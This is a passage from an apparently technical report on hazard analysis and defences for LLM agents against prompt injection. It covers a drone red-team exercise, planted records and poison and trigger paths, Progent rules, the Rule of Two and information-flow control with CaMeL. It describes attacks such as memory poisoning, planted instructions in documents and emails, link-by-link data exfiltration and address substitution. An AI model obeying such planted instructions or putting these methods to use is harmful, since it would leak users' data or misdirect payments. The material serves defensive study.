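Walsh and colleagues describe in detail three attacks meant to cause the same unsafe control action, in which the drone gives no alert when an unidentified person is present.

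| Attack | Defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders disguise themselves as friendly forces | Friendly forces carry AprilTags, printed markers that a camera can recognise | Fails |
| Intruders wear adversarial patches, patterns designed to make an image-recognition model miss them | The defenders considered training the model on such patches and processing the images first | Undecided without a practical test |
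| Intruders create ambiguous signals elsewhere, which the drones leave their route to investigate | None | Succeeds |

The marker gives the system evidence of identity that does not depend on how a person dresses, just as C-2 does not depend on what an invoice says. The marker protects the base only while intruders cannot copy it, which could be hard to ensure for a printed pattern.

The third attack resembles a poisoned tool output that contains no instruction, so a detector of planted commands would find nothing. The drone's sensors and software work as designed, but the intruders control what is in the sensors' view.

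The attackers proposed 21 attacks. Twenty were relevant to the system, and the defenders had not anticipated 11. Three succeeded fully, seven succeeded in part and 11 failed. The attacks include prompt injection through the physical environment, which could mean placing written words where a camera will see them. Another poisons the language model's memory with false positives. For instance, the attackers might stage harmless alarms until the model's records make a real one look routine. Many of the others, such as jamming the radio, draining the battery or stretching thin wires across a flight path, do not involve language, so these figures do not measure the success rate of prompt injection.

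The mixture of attacks is itself a finding. Walsh and colleagues cite 2025 research from their own institute, which found that people who test generative AI by attacking it focus on the model and lose sight of the rest of the system and of real harm. They conclude that STPA-Sec gave their attackers a wider view.

The exercise was limited to one game about one system, and both teams drew on the same theory. The outcomes also seem to rest on the participants' reasoning rather than on flights, since the patch attack was left undecided for lack of a practical test.

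### Text that someone else supplies

A system that the Software Engineering Institute had studied two years earlier was a more natural candidate for an analysis of planted documents than the drones or the calendar agent, neither of which required one. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) examines a program that answers questions about military planning orders, which can each run to more than 100 pages. The program searches a collection of records and passes what it finds to a language model. The loss is a planning decision based on faulty information.

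Schulker lists 17 unsafe control actions across the embedding model (which converts a question into numbers for the search), the retrieval software, the language model, the interface and the people who use the answers. Examples include the retrieval software returning irrelevant records, the language model giving a false answer and a person failing to check the output.

He then compared this list with published ways of measuring language models, some of which had no bearing on the losses. The list contains two security failures, a model that shares information it should withhold and a system that admits unauthorised people, but the research literature did not help to measure such risks.

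That complaint, from January 2024, is now partly out of date. Researchers can use test sets such as *ClawSafety* and *LLMail-Inject* to measure how often planted text misleads a model, but the results still apply to particular attacks on particular models. Schulker wanted to know which measurements are relevant to a given loss in a given system. To tell whether an attack success rate is relevant, someone must first trace the attack to that loss.

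None of the 17 entries mentions a planted record. The closest entry is about irrelevant records, but an attacker would make a planted record as relevant as possible, as the EchoLeak email was. A planted record is a cause of a false answer, and STPA covers causes in its fourth step, so the omission is not a mistake. It would become one if the developers stopped at the third step and built their tests from the list, because a test of whether the search finds relevant records would count the planted one as a success.

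*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, from July 2026, identifies hostile text as a danger. Its researchers built a tool in which language models draft an STPA, and then applied STPA to the tool. One of the tool's control actions is to take in a description of the system under analysis, which somebody else may have written. The researchers checked this and the tool's other control actions against the four types of unsafe control action, and found that a tampered description could steer the analysis. For instance, a supplier could hide a line in the description of a brake controller telling the tool to leave out a known hazard.

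The resulting constraint requires the tool to check where its input came from and whether anyone has altered it, and to ignore any planted instruction and report it to the engineer. Ordinary software could carry out the check, but ignoring the instruction depends on the model, which the instruction is meant to mislead.

The researchers derived eight governing principles in this way and mapped each to the place in the code that enforces it. Most have a specific mechanism, such as a log file, a stored fingerprint of the instructions or a gate that stops a faulty report from leaving the tool. The entry for hostile descriptions lists only "prompt-injection resistance", which is a goal rather than a mechanism.

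Two features of the tool limit the harm but don't remove it. Each call to the model starts without conversation history, so a sentence planted in the description does not carry over from one step to the next. However, the tool supplies the description again when the model lists the losses, the hazards and the control structure, so the sentence returns each time. The code also creates a slot for each type of unsafe control action under every command, and the model cannot skip one. But a planted sentence could still shorten the analysis, because the model lists the commands from the description and can mark a slot as not applicable.

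The experiments provide little evidence that the constraint works. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, including prompt injection through the description, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. A set of 21 principles about how to write an analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85. Adding the eight governing principles to the fullest version of the instructions made no measurable difference.

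The researchers had expected this, because the eight principles mostly concern logs and version records, which a single request does not test. But a single request can test prompt injection, so their explanation does not cover it. The average was already so close to the maximum that an improvement on a few requests could easily have gone unnoticed.

In another experiment, the researchers ran the tool on a code-review assistant whose description never mentions prompt injection. The models still concluded that the assistant should treat code changes from outsiders as untrusted data. This is weaker evidence than it looks that an analyst would think of prompt injection without a reminder, because the models' instructions contained all eight principles, one of which tells the model to list a tampered description as an unsafe control action.

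A better test is to have the tool analyse itself with no principles in its instructions. Over three runs, two older models covered an average of 4.7 of the eight subjects, compared with 3.0 when given all the principles. The models evidently do not need to be told about most of these subjects, but it is unclear from the average whether they found prompt injection. The count also relies on matching key phrases, and no safety engineers have scored the same analyses.

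Another STPA paper, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), classifies the ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. Its scope excludes malevolent people and outside agents that subvert the controls. The paper demonstrates its approach on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. That example would be a natural place to add an adversary, since the people under surveillance write the text that the agents read.

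### Poison paths and trigger paths

Planting text and getting an agent to read it are separate events, and an analysis that treats them as one can overlook a place to intervene. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026), from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, builds a method around this distinction for in-car voice assistants. The method starts from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, rather than STPA. The standard requires analysts to keep what they are protecting separate from the ways of attacking it.

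A car's assistant may communicate with outside services, such as a restaurant's booking agent, through Google's Agent2Agent protocol. The protocol checks who sent a message but leaves the receiving agent to check its content. It also does not distinguish a person's instructions from another agent's, so both enter the context with equal standing. An attacker who took over a genuine booking service could therefore use it to send the car false warnings or commands.

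Stappen and colleagues draw such a system as a graph. Its nodes are either actors, such as the driver, the car's assistant and outside agents, or data stores, such as a mailbox, a calendar or the assistant's memory. The four kinds of link show an actor reading from a store, writing to a store, starting a conversation with another actor, or responding in a conversation that the other actor started.

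A poison path is the route hostile material takes towards its victim. A trigger path is the series of actions that gets the victim to take it in. In EchoLeak, the poison path was the email to an employee, and the trigger was any ordinary question that led Copilot to retrieve it. CurXecute, a flaw in the code editor Cursor, worked the same way. An attacker left instructions in a public channel of the messaging service Slack, which had no effect until a user asked the agent about that channel.

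A trigger path consists of the same kinds of link as a poison path, so it can be an attack in its own right, with the aim of making someone act. Stappen and colleagues estimate the effort of each step in an attack as

$$\text{Cost(step)} = \text{Cost(push poison)} + \text{Cost(activation trigger)} + \text{Cost(consumption trigger)}$$

Pushing the poison means writing it to a store or sending it to an actor. An attacker who can only respond needs an activation trigger to get the victim to start a conversation. An attacker needs a consumption trigger if the poison is in a store that the victim does not check on its own. Stappen and colleagues built a program that takes a diagram of a system, an attacker and a target, and looks for the attacks that take the least effort.

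The formula probably makes some attacks look harder than they are. In EchoLeak and CurXecute, a user triggered the attack with a normal request, so the attacker did no work at that step. The paper is also inconsistent about agents that read on their own. It describes automatic checking of new emails as a case the program handles, but its limitations exclude victims who take in poison by themselves and give regular email checks as an example. The studio's assistant runs on a schedule, summarising new mail every morning.

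An STPA analyst can apply the distinction by treating every read as a control action. In the third step, reading the inbox looks harmless until the analyst adds a context, such as "while the assistant is holding confidential client invoices". A constraint can then block either path. Keeping strangers from writing to a store blocks the poison path, but doing so would make a mailbox useless. Keeping the assistant from reading strangers' mail while it holds secrets blocks the trigger path, even for a hostile email that has been in the mailbox for months.

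In another of their examples, an attacker uses a manipulated WhatsApp message to persuade the driver to give the assistant a harmful command. The command comes from the assistant's real user, so even a model that perfectly separated users from strangers would obey it. Only a limit on what the command can do would help. S-5 is similar in that the user approves a harmful payment, but in the WhatsApp example the attacker deceives the driver directly, without first misleading the assistant.

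Stappen and colleagues acknowledge that their program shows whether a path exists but not how likely an attack is to succeed. It treats every link as equally easy to exploit and assumes that the set of connected agents never changes. They have not yet tested it on a production system.

### Shared conclusions

The analyses begin with harm to people or to a mission, and only then look for technical causes. Doshi and colleagues base their losses on stakeholders' values. Stappen and colleagues derive seven categories of harm from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including bodily health, privacy and loss of money. Stappen and colleagues followed a car-industry standard rather than STPA, so starting from harm does not depend on Leveson's theory.

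They also criticise a widely used list of threats to AI agents, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, for mixing causes with consequences. By their count, seven of its ten categories describe attack methods, two describe results and one combines both. An engineer working through such a list cannot tell whether it covers everything worth protecting. "Memory poisoning", for example, could lead to a leaked location, a frightening false alarm or biased advice, and each calls for a different constraint.

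Two of the groups want some of the enforcement outside the model. Doshi and colleagues propose software that intercepts every tool call. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* runs checks in ordinary code after the model has finished. In the drone exercise, the disguise attack failed because a marker system did not rely on the person's appearance. These studies provide only slight evidence for external enforcement, consisting of a formal model, a tool that was not tested on this point and one outcome in a game. Working systems that limit privileges and data flow provide better evidence.

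### How complete an analysis can be

Leveson and Thomas compare STPA with other methods of analysis. In the drone exercise, attackers tried to defeat an STPA-Sec analysis, and the defenders had anticipated 10 of the 21 attacks (48%).

The defenders covered 10 of the 21 attacks. If those were a random sample of all possible attacks, the defenders' true coverage would probably lie between 26% and 70% (the 95% confidence interval). But the sample was not random, because the attackers were looking for ways around the defences, which would make the coverage look worse than it was. Both teams also used the same theory, so they would both have missed any attack that the theory tends to hide, which would make the coverage look better. The figure is therefore a rough guide at most, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that one careful pass finds nearly everything.

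The gaps arose outside the four types of unsafe control action, which are the only part of the method proven complete. Analysts list hazards in the first step, and that list omitted the uncontrollable drone. They anticipate attacks in the fourth step.

The control structure in the second step can also be incomplete, and what it includes can depend heavily on who draws it. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, five language models analysed the same three hardware systems with the same instructions. The most concise model produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and the most thorough produced 183. The code creates four slots for each command, so the first model listed about 11 commands per system and the second about 46. Each analysis covered all four types for every command on its list, so each was complete relative to that list. A longer list is not necessarily better, because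 a model can split one command into several. Still, a difference this large suggests that an analyst should compare the control structure with a second person's before relying on anything built on it.

Failing to foresee an attack does less harm if the constraint does not depend on knowing the attack. Walsh and colleagues asked their defenders to prefer measures that work across many scenarios. The marker system falls short of that standard because it counters disguise but not decoys. A rule that some drones must always stay on their planned routes would have weakened the decoy attack even if no defender had thought of it, whether the decoy was a light, a noise or a moving shape. The studio's list of approved recipients (C-1) has the same advantage over a filter for suspicious phrases.

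## Limits on what the agent is permitted to do

Privilege constraints, such as the studio's list of approved recipients, are designed for the possibility that an attacker controls everything the model writes. They limit the damage by restricting which tool calls the surrounding software will carry out. The worst an attacker can do through the tools is then the most harmful sequence of permitted calls. An analyst can work this out from the permissions, without predicting how the model will react to untried wording.

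### Whose authority a tool call carries

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other national bodies, gives an example of a confused deputy in purchasing. To avoid friction, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at installation. An intruder then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, through carefully worded requests, gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection.

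The financial system in this example finds the agent's credentials valid. Credentials identify the caller but not who wanted the call. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

Knowing who made a request solves part of the problem. In another of the guidance's examples, someone outside the IT department asks an update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Software could prevent this by permitting only the calls in $G \cap U$, where $G$ is the set of calls open to the agent and $U$ is the set the requester could make directly.

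That rule does nothing against a planted instruction. When a stranger's email makes the studio's assistant send out client invoices, the mail server receives a call made on behalf of the bookkeeper, who may email anyone. The permitted set has to shrink further, to the calls that the present task needs:

$$A = G \cap U \cap T$$

The principle of least privilege is to keep $A$ as small as the work allows. $T$ provides most of the protection against indirect injection, but it is also the hardest set to specify, because users describe their tasks in ordinary language and often don't know in advance what a task will involve.

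### Removing powers before the task starts

The simplest limit is to give the agent read-only access unless its task needs more. The agent in the GitHub demonstration only needed to read open issues, and with read-only access it could not have published the pull request that contained the user's salary. But an agent with read-only access can still leak data through a tool that fetches web pages, as in S-3.

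Narrow and short-lived credentials are often recommended together, but they stop different attacks. A short lifetime limits theft because a stolen credential works only until it expires. Someone published the altered version of Cline eight days after the company began replacing its exposed credentials, and a credential issued for a single nightly release job would almost certainly have expired by then. When an agent follows a planted instruction, it makes the call itself while its credential is valid, so only the credential's scope matters.

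The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that each permission should cover only the resources, operations and period that a job needs, and that the agent should receive credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use. They also say that software should check permissions at every request. In one of their examples, a customer-support agent relies on permission decisions stored at start-up. After an intruder takes over a scheduling component, the agent keeps using those old decisions to reach account functions that should have required a new check, and the intruder moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

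Another option is to give the agent only the tools each task needs. An assistant needs a sending tool to email an update but not to summarise unread mail, and without that tool an instruction planted in the mail cannot make the assistant send anything. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested a defence of this kind, in which a language model picks the necessary tools before the agent starts and the software removes the others. This defence stopped fewer attacks than their own system, and the agent completed fewer tasks with it. They say this is because the defence can only block a tool completely or allow every use of it.

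The joint guidance suggests a list of approved tools that also specifies the approved version of each. This would protect against rug pulls if the software treats a rewritten tool description as a new version.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can reach only the files and network addresses its operator allows. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers, describes a web research assistant whose browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins, so there is no logged-in account for a hostile page to misuse. The government agencies add that agents should have no write access to their logs, so that a misled agent can't erase the record of its actions.

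A sandbox can fail through anything it shares with other systems, as happened with Cline's shared file store. An analyst drawing the control structure has to include such stores as well as network addresses, because an agent can affect systems outside the sandbox by writing a file that another program later loads.

### Rules on tool names and arguments

Shi and colleagues built Progent to restrict agents more finely than by removing whole tools. It sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids the use of a tool and can set conditions on the arguments. Progent applies forbidding rules before allowing ones and blocks any call that no rule covers.

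Suppose the studio's user asks the assistant to pay the day's invoices as long as each is under 500 dollars. In Progent's notation, suitable rules might be:

```
forbid pay when { not (account in ["2041-88", "7713-05"]) }, fallback request user inspection
forbid pay when { 2000 < amount }, fallback request user inspection
allow  pay when { amount < 500 }, fallback return "Payment not allowed"
```

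The altered invoice in S-2 is for 340 dollars, which the rule on small payments would allow, but the account is not on the list, so Progent blocks the payment and refers it to the user. If the agent tries a payment tool that no rule mentions, Progent blocks that too and returns an error message so that the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

Progent lets an organisation write fixed rules for all tasks, and a language model writes further rules from each user request. The studio would have to write the account list itself, because the user's request contains no account numbers. It should leave the permission to pay out of the fixed rules, because Progent consults the rules for the task only if the fixed rules neither allow nor forbid a call. A fixed permission would let the assistant pay invoices even when the user asked only for a summary.

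An agent sometimes learns what a task requires only while carrying it out. In Shi and colleagues' running example, a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The list is to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on the messaging service Slack. At first the agent is allowed only to search for Alice's email. Once the agent has read the list, a language model proposes new rules that would let the agent read other emails and post to Slack.

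Letting a model rewrite the rules after it has read strangers' text could defeat the purpose, so Progent checks every proposal with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current rules permit, the solver tests whether the proposed rules $P'$ satisfy

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Progent applies a proposed rule change at once if it only removes permissions, and requires approval if it adds any. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the instruction misleads the model that writes the rules into proposing permission to send email, that permission would be new, so Progent would require approval.

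An attacker can exploit the removal of permissions, which Shi and colleagues regard as safe. Suppose the studio has no account list and its rules permit a payment to any account. The model reads the altered invoice and proposes to restrict payments to the account number printed there. Because this narrows the permissions, it needs no approval, and from then on Progent would allow the payment to the intruder and block one to the real supplier. The solver's check that the permitted set has not grown does not prevent this, because the set already contained the harmful call.

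Shi and colleagues evaluated a revised version, dated May 2026, on two sets of tests. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, with instructions planted in the tool outputs. ASB has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates.

| Agent's model | Test | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
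| Claude Sonnet 4 | AgentDojo | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | AgentDojo | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The GPT-4o agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it, and agents using other models completed at most slightly fewer. During attacks, agents with Progent completed more of their tasks than unprotected agents did. Most of the protection came from the rules the model wrote before reading any outside content. Those rules alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%.

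Shi and colleagues ran these tests with every expansion approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The check on new permissions therefore could not stop anything, so the headline figures do not measure the solver's guarantee. The low rates show that a language model usually writes sensible rules. On AgentDojo, the rate was lower still when all expansions were refused, and it reached 0% when a person reviewed the first set of rules and each expansion. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so such a reviewer would have few to read.

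On ASB, most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, the attack success rate fell to zero.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent for relying on error-prone hand-written rules and for an update mechanism that hostile text might use to relax them. The solver addresses the second criticism if somebody examines the expansions. The rules still have to be right, and S-2 shows how much can depend on a single list.

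Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking an agent into preferring the attacker's product among several valid choices. They also exclude attacks that change only the agent's text, so Progent does not prevent the misleading summary in S-4. Progent cannot yet handle agents that click on a screen. The version that users can install without altering the agent misses any built-in tool that doesn't pass through its check.

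### Rules about combinations of powers

Rules that apply to one call at a time can miss harm caused by a combination of calls, as in the GitHub demonstration. Chu describes this as typical of attacks on agents. Two widely used rules of thumb therefore limit which powers an agent may hold at the same time.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

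- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

To steal secrets through prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to the secrets and can send data out. An agent with only two of these capabilities cannot complete the theft. For example, an agent that reads hostile email and knows secrets cannot leak them if it has no way to send anything out.

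Meta took up the idea four months later and widened it. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta's rule is that an agent should have at most two of the following properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously. It needs a person to approve its actions, or some other reliable form of supervision. Adding "change state" to the last property extends it to deletions, purchases and payments, which can happen without leaking any data.

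Meta's own example is an email assistant much like the studio's, and its guide gives a way to remove each property. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders [BC], work without private data [AC], or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft [AB]. The five scenarios from the worked analysis show where these remedies hold:

| Scenario | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
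|---|---|---|
| S-1: sends client invoices to a stranger | Covers it | Covers it |
| S-2: pays into an altered account | Does not cover it | Covers it, if the remedy limits who can be paid |
| S-3: leaks data by fetching a page | Covers it, if the analyst counts fetching as communication | The same |
| S-4: leaves out the supplier's warning | Does not cover it | Does not cover it |
| S-5: user approves a misdescribed payment | Does not cover it | Requires the approval that fails |

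The two rules differ most clearly in S-2. An assistant that could read and pay invoices, but could not email outsiders or fetch pages, would mostly satisfy Willison's rule, though it could still send stolen data in a payment's written reference. Allowing only preset wording in the reference would close that route, but the assistant would still pay the intruder.

The same assistant has all three properties listed in the Rule of Two. The invoice is an untrustworthy input, the payment service is a sensitive system, and paying changes state. Of Meta's remedies, reading mail only from trusted senders fails here because the intruder writes from the supplier's real mailbox. Paying only confirmed accounts, which is constraint C-2 from the worked analysis, does work.

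For S-3, Meta's example of a travel assistant is more useful than the rule itself. The assistant may open only web addresses that came from trusted sources, never addresses it has constructed. If "trusted" excludes pages the agent has merely visited, this restriction would also stop the attack that spelled out a user's name through a series of links, because those links came from the attacker's page.

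An assistant that only reads mail and writes summaries has properties [A] and [B], so the Rule of Two allows it to run unattended, and S-4 requires nothing more. The rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answer, which Meta classes as a lower-consequence outcome. At the studio, the missing message was a warning about a fraudulent account, so leaving it out could lead to a stolen payment.

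In S-5, the supervision itself fails. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, but the bookkeeper does read the request. The rule works here only if the approval request also meets C-5.

Memory also weakens the Rule of Two. Meta treats a new session as a fresh start because its context is empty, but a poisoned memory can carry an attacker's text into that session. An analyst therefore has to count saved notes as untrustworthy input.

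Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through. It could browse the web first and then open internal systems, provided that it permanently loses the ability to communicate when it does so. Text from the web stays in the context after the switch, so the agent's later answers may be wrong, but it cannot send what it finds to the attacker.

### What the limits cost

Most of the work people want from an assistant involves reading strangers' messages, knowing the user's affairs and acting on both. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people don't yet appreciate how far the trifecta restricts what agents can be used for. Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses will be hard to fit into its rule, such as background processes, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

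Doshi and colleagues would give up some autonomy and usefulness in return for guarantees. They argue that narrow, task-specific agents are easier to secure and still valuable to companies. They would let developers choose how much autonomy an agent has based on the losses at stake, and would use no agent in some high-stakes settings.

Cline's issue-sorting agent supports the case for limiting permissions. Its job was to read strangers' posts, so it could not avoid untrusted text, but sorting issues requires few permissions. An agent that could only attach a label and post a comment could have done much of the job. A planted instruction could still have made it apply a wrong label, which someone could fix in a few seconds. Cline's agent could run any command on its machine, and the attack depended on that.

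The Progent results also suggest that fine limits interfere less with an agent's work than coarse ones, since rules about tool arguments preserved the agents' usefulness better than removing tools did. Shi and colleagues note that in many of the tasks the user's request clearly defined the goal, which makes suitable rules easier to write. A request such as "Deal with the day's invoices" is vaguer, and an agent handling it would need wider permissions or would have to ask the user more questions.

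The argument for narrow agents weakens once a firm connects them. In the customer-service system where a customer's text reached the agent that moves money, the agents together have a combination of powers that no single agent has. Connected agents have to satisfy the Rule of Two as a single system, or software has to restrict what one agent can pass to the next.

### The joint government guidance

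*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* goes further than Doshi and colleagues. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May, together with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency, and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes that have little value.

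Much of the rest concerns privilege. Applied to the studio, the main requests would mean the following:

| What the agencies ask for | What the studio would have to do |
|---|---|
| Only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Take client invoices and payments away from the assistant |
| Permissions limited to exact resources, operations and times | Open today's mail to the assistant, not the whole archive |
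| Credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use | Enable the payment tool when the user asks for a payment, and disable it afterwards |
| Agents cannot change their own privileges | Keep the assistant from adding an address to the approved list |
| Designers or operators decide when a person must approve | Have the payment service ask every time, whatever the assistant concludes |
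| Access that grows in stages, with a way to reverse it | Start with summaries, and withdraw a power if something goes wrong |

The first row rules out most of the work the studio bought the assistant to do. Without that row, the others still reduce the studio's risk, but none of them alone prevents S-2. The payment tool would be enabled when the false invoice arrived, because the user had just asked the assistant to pay the day's invoices.

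The guidance lists dozens of practices but gives no measurements of how much each one helps, so an organisation with limited time has little basis for choosing among them. The agencies recommend STPA and STPA-Sec for planned and existing systems, and these methods could help with the choice. They argue that analysing single components is insufficient because risks in agent systems often come from interactions between components rather than isolated flaws. For investigating incidents, they recommend a related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST). They do not include a worked analysis of an agent.

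An analysis like the studio's connects the practices to particular losses. Shorter-lived credentials, for example, would not prevent UCA-5, paying into the wrong account. UCA-1, the missing warning, involves no excess privilege, since the assistant needs to read the mail to summarise it.

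## Limits on where data may flow

An intruder in the paper supplier's mailbox can ask for client invoices, and the studio's list of approved recipients will not block the reply, because the supplier is on the list. To block that reply but still allow a harmless email about a delivery date, software needs a record of where an email's contents came from and who may see them.

In information-flow control, software labels data, carries the labels along as the agent combines the data, and blocks any movement that breaks a policy. Dorothy Denning published the mathematical model in 1976, and several research groups have since adapted it to language-model agents.

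### Labels and how they combine

An integrity label marks a piece of data as untrusted (U) if an outsider could have written it, and as trusted (T) otherwise. A confidentiality label records who may read the data. The simplest has two values, secret and public, but a set of permitted readers is more useful. For an email, that set is the sender and the recipients.

If the agent derives a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the software gives $z$ the join of their labels:

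$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

For integrity, the join is U if either input is U. For confidentiality, the join is the intersection of the two sets of readers, because only someone allowed to read both sources may read a mixture of them. If the assistant combines a quote the studio sent to one client with an email from another client, only the studio may read the result, so its label is more restrictive than either original label.

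A language model's output can depend on anything in its context, so the software gives each output the join of all the labels in the context. It then checks every tool call the model requests. A call to tool $f$ with arguments $a_1, \dots, a_n$ may go ahead if

$$\ell \sqsubseteq \pi_f \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_i \sqsubseteq \pi_i \text{ for every } i$$

Here $\ell$ is the label of the context in which the model chose the call, $\ell_i$ is the label of argument $a_i$, and $\pi_f$ and $\pi_i$ are the most restrictive labels that the policy accepts. The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "is no more restrictive than".

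According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, two policies are enough for most practical purposes:

- **Trusted action.** The model chose the call in a trusted context.
- **Permitted flow.** Everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it.

The policies require a trusted action for tools that change something, such as a payment tool. A tool that sends data out needs either a trusted action or recipients who were already allowed to see the data. A user can therefore share a secret file on purpose, but an agent that has read a stranger's text can send data only to those recipients.

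### Two attacks, step by step

In S-1, a stranger's invoice email contains an instruction to send back the last three client invoices. The labels on the assistant's context change as it works:

| Step | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper asks the assistant to deal with the day's invoices | Trusted | Anyone |
| The assistant reads the stranger's email | Untrusted | The studio and the stranger |
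| The assistant opens invoices to three different clients | Untrusted | The studio |
| The assistant asks to email the invoices to the stranger | Untrusted | The studio |

The last call fails both policies because the context is untrusted and the stranger is not a permitted reader of the invoices. The software blocks the call or refers it to the bookkeeper without needing to recognise the email as an attack. It would do the same if the request came from the supplier's real mailbox, so it covers the gap left by the list of approved recipients.

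Permitted flow limits what an attack can achieve but doesn't prevent the attack. Suppose the stranger's email contains an instruction to reply that the studio accepts a quote. The assistant has read nothing else yet, so the stranger is a permitted reader of everything in the context, and the software sends the reply. No data has leaked, but the studio has made a promise that nobody there intended (H-3). To prevent this, the policy would have to require a trusted action for every outgoing email.

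In S-3, the assistant adds a client's name and latest quote to the address of a supplier's portal and fetches the page. The software can stop this if it treats fetching a page as sending data to the site's owner. The address contains data that only the studio and the client may read, so the request fails the permitted-flow check. Encoding the data, as in the ShadowLeak attack, would not get the request past the check, because the encoded text keeps the label of the original.

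The same check blocks the attack that spelled out a user's name by following one link per letter. The model chooses each address in a context that includes the name, so each address inherits the name's label and the software does not fetch even the first link.

### How one email restricts the rest of the task

Once the assistant has read one email from an outsider, its context stays untrusted, so the bookkeeper can no longer ask it to pay a bill in the same conversation. After it has read mail from several people, it may also be unable to email any of them, because none of them is allowed to read the whole context.

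*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent. In that test, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent using GPT-4o. With labels and policy checks, none succeeded, but the agent completed only 20% of the Slack tasks, compared with 93.3% without the checks.

One way to loosen the restriction is to work out which parts of the context influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues describe an earlier method that finds the influential messages and has the model answer again using only those. The new answer cannot depend on the text left out, so the software can safely give it a less restrictive label. The other approach is to keep untrusted text out of the context.

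### Planning before reading

If a user asks an agent to forward their three newest emails to an accountant, the agent can plan the whole task before it sees any of the emails. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent. Let $D$ be the set of possible states of the user's data and $[\![t]\!](d)$ the set of action sequences that complete task $t$ in state $d$. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

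$$\bigcap_{d \in D} [\![t]\!](d) \neq \varnothing$$

An agent can complete such a task without the model reading the emails. The software stores each email in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, which the model passes to the sending tool.

Summarising the emails is harder because some model has to read them. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It stores its summary in a variable, which the privileged model can tell the software to display without receiving the contents. A planted instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot send anything.

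Costa and colleagues classify about a quarter of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing only sealed packages, and about half as also needing a quarantined model. The rest, about a fifth, are data-dependent, meaning that the right actions depend on what the agent finds, as in "if someone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar". Over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent.

The two-model design also has a security flaw. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits Google DeepMind researchers with finding it. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes. The privileged model plans the task correctly and leaves the quarantined model to find the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined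 model may return the attacker's address instead, and the agent then sends the document there. The attack changes a value that the plan uses without changing the plan itself.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) to fix this flaw and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

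```
notes   = find_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes, type=EmailAddress)
title   = ask_quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes, type=Text)
send_email(to=address, attachment=get_file(title))
```

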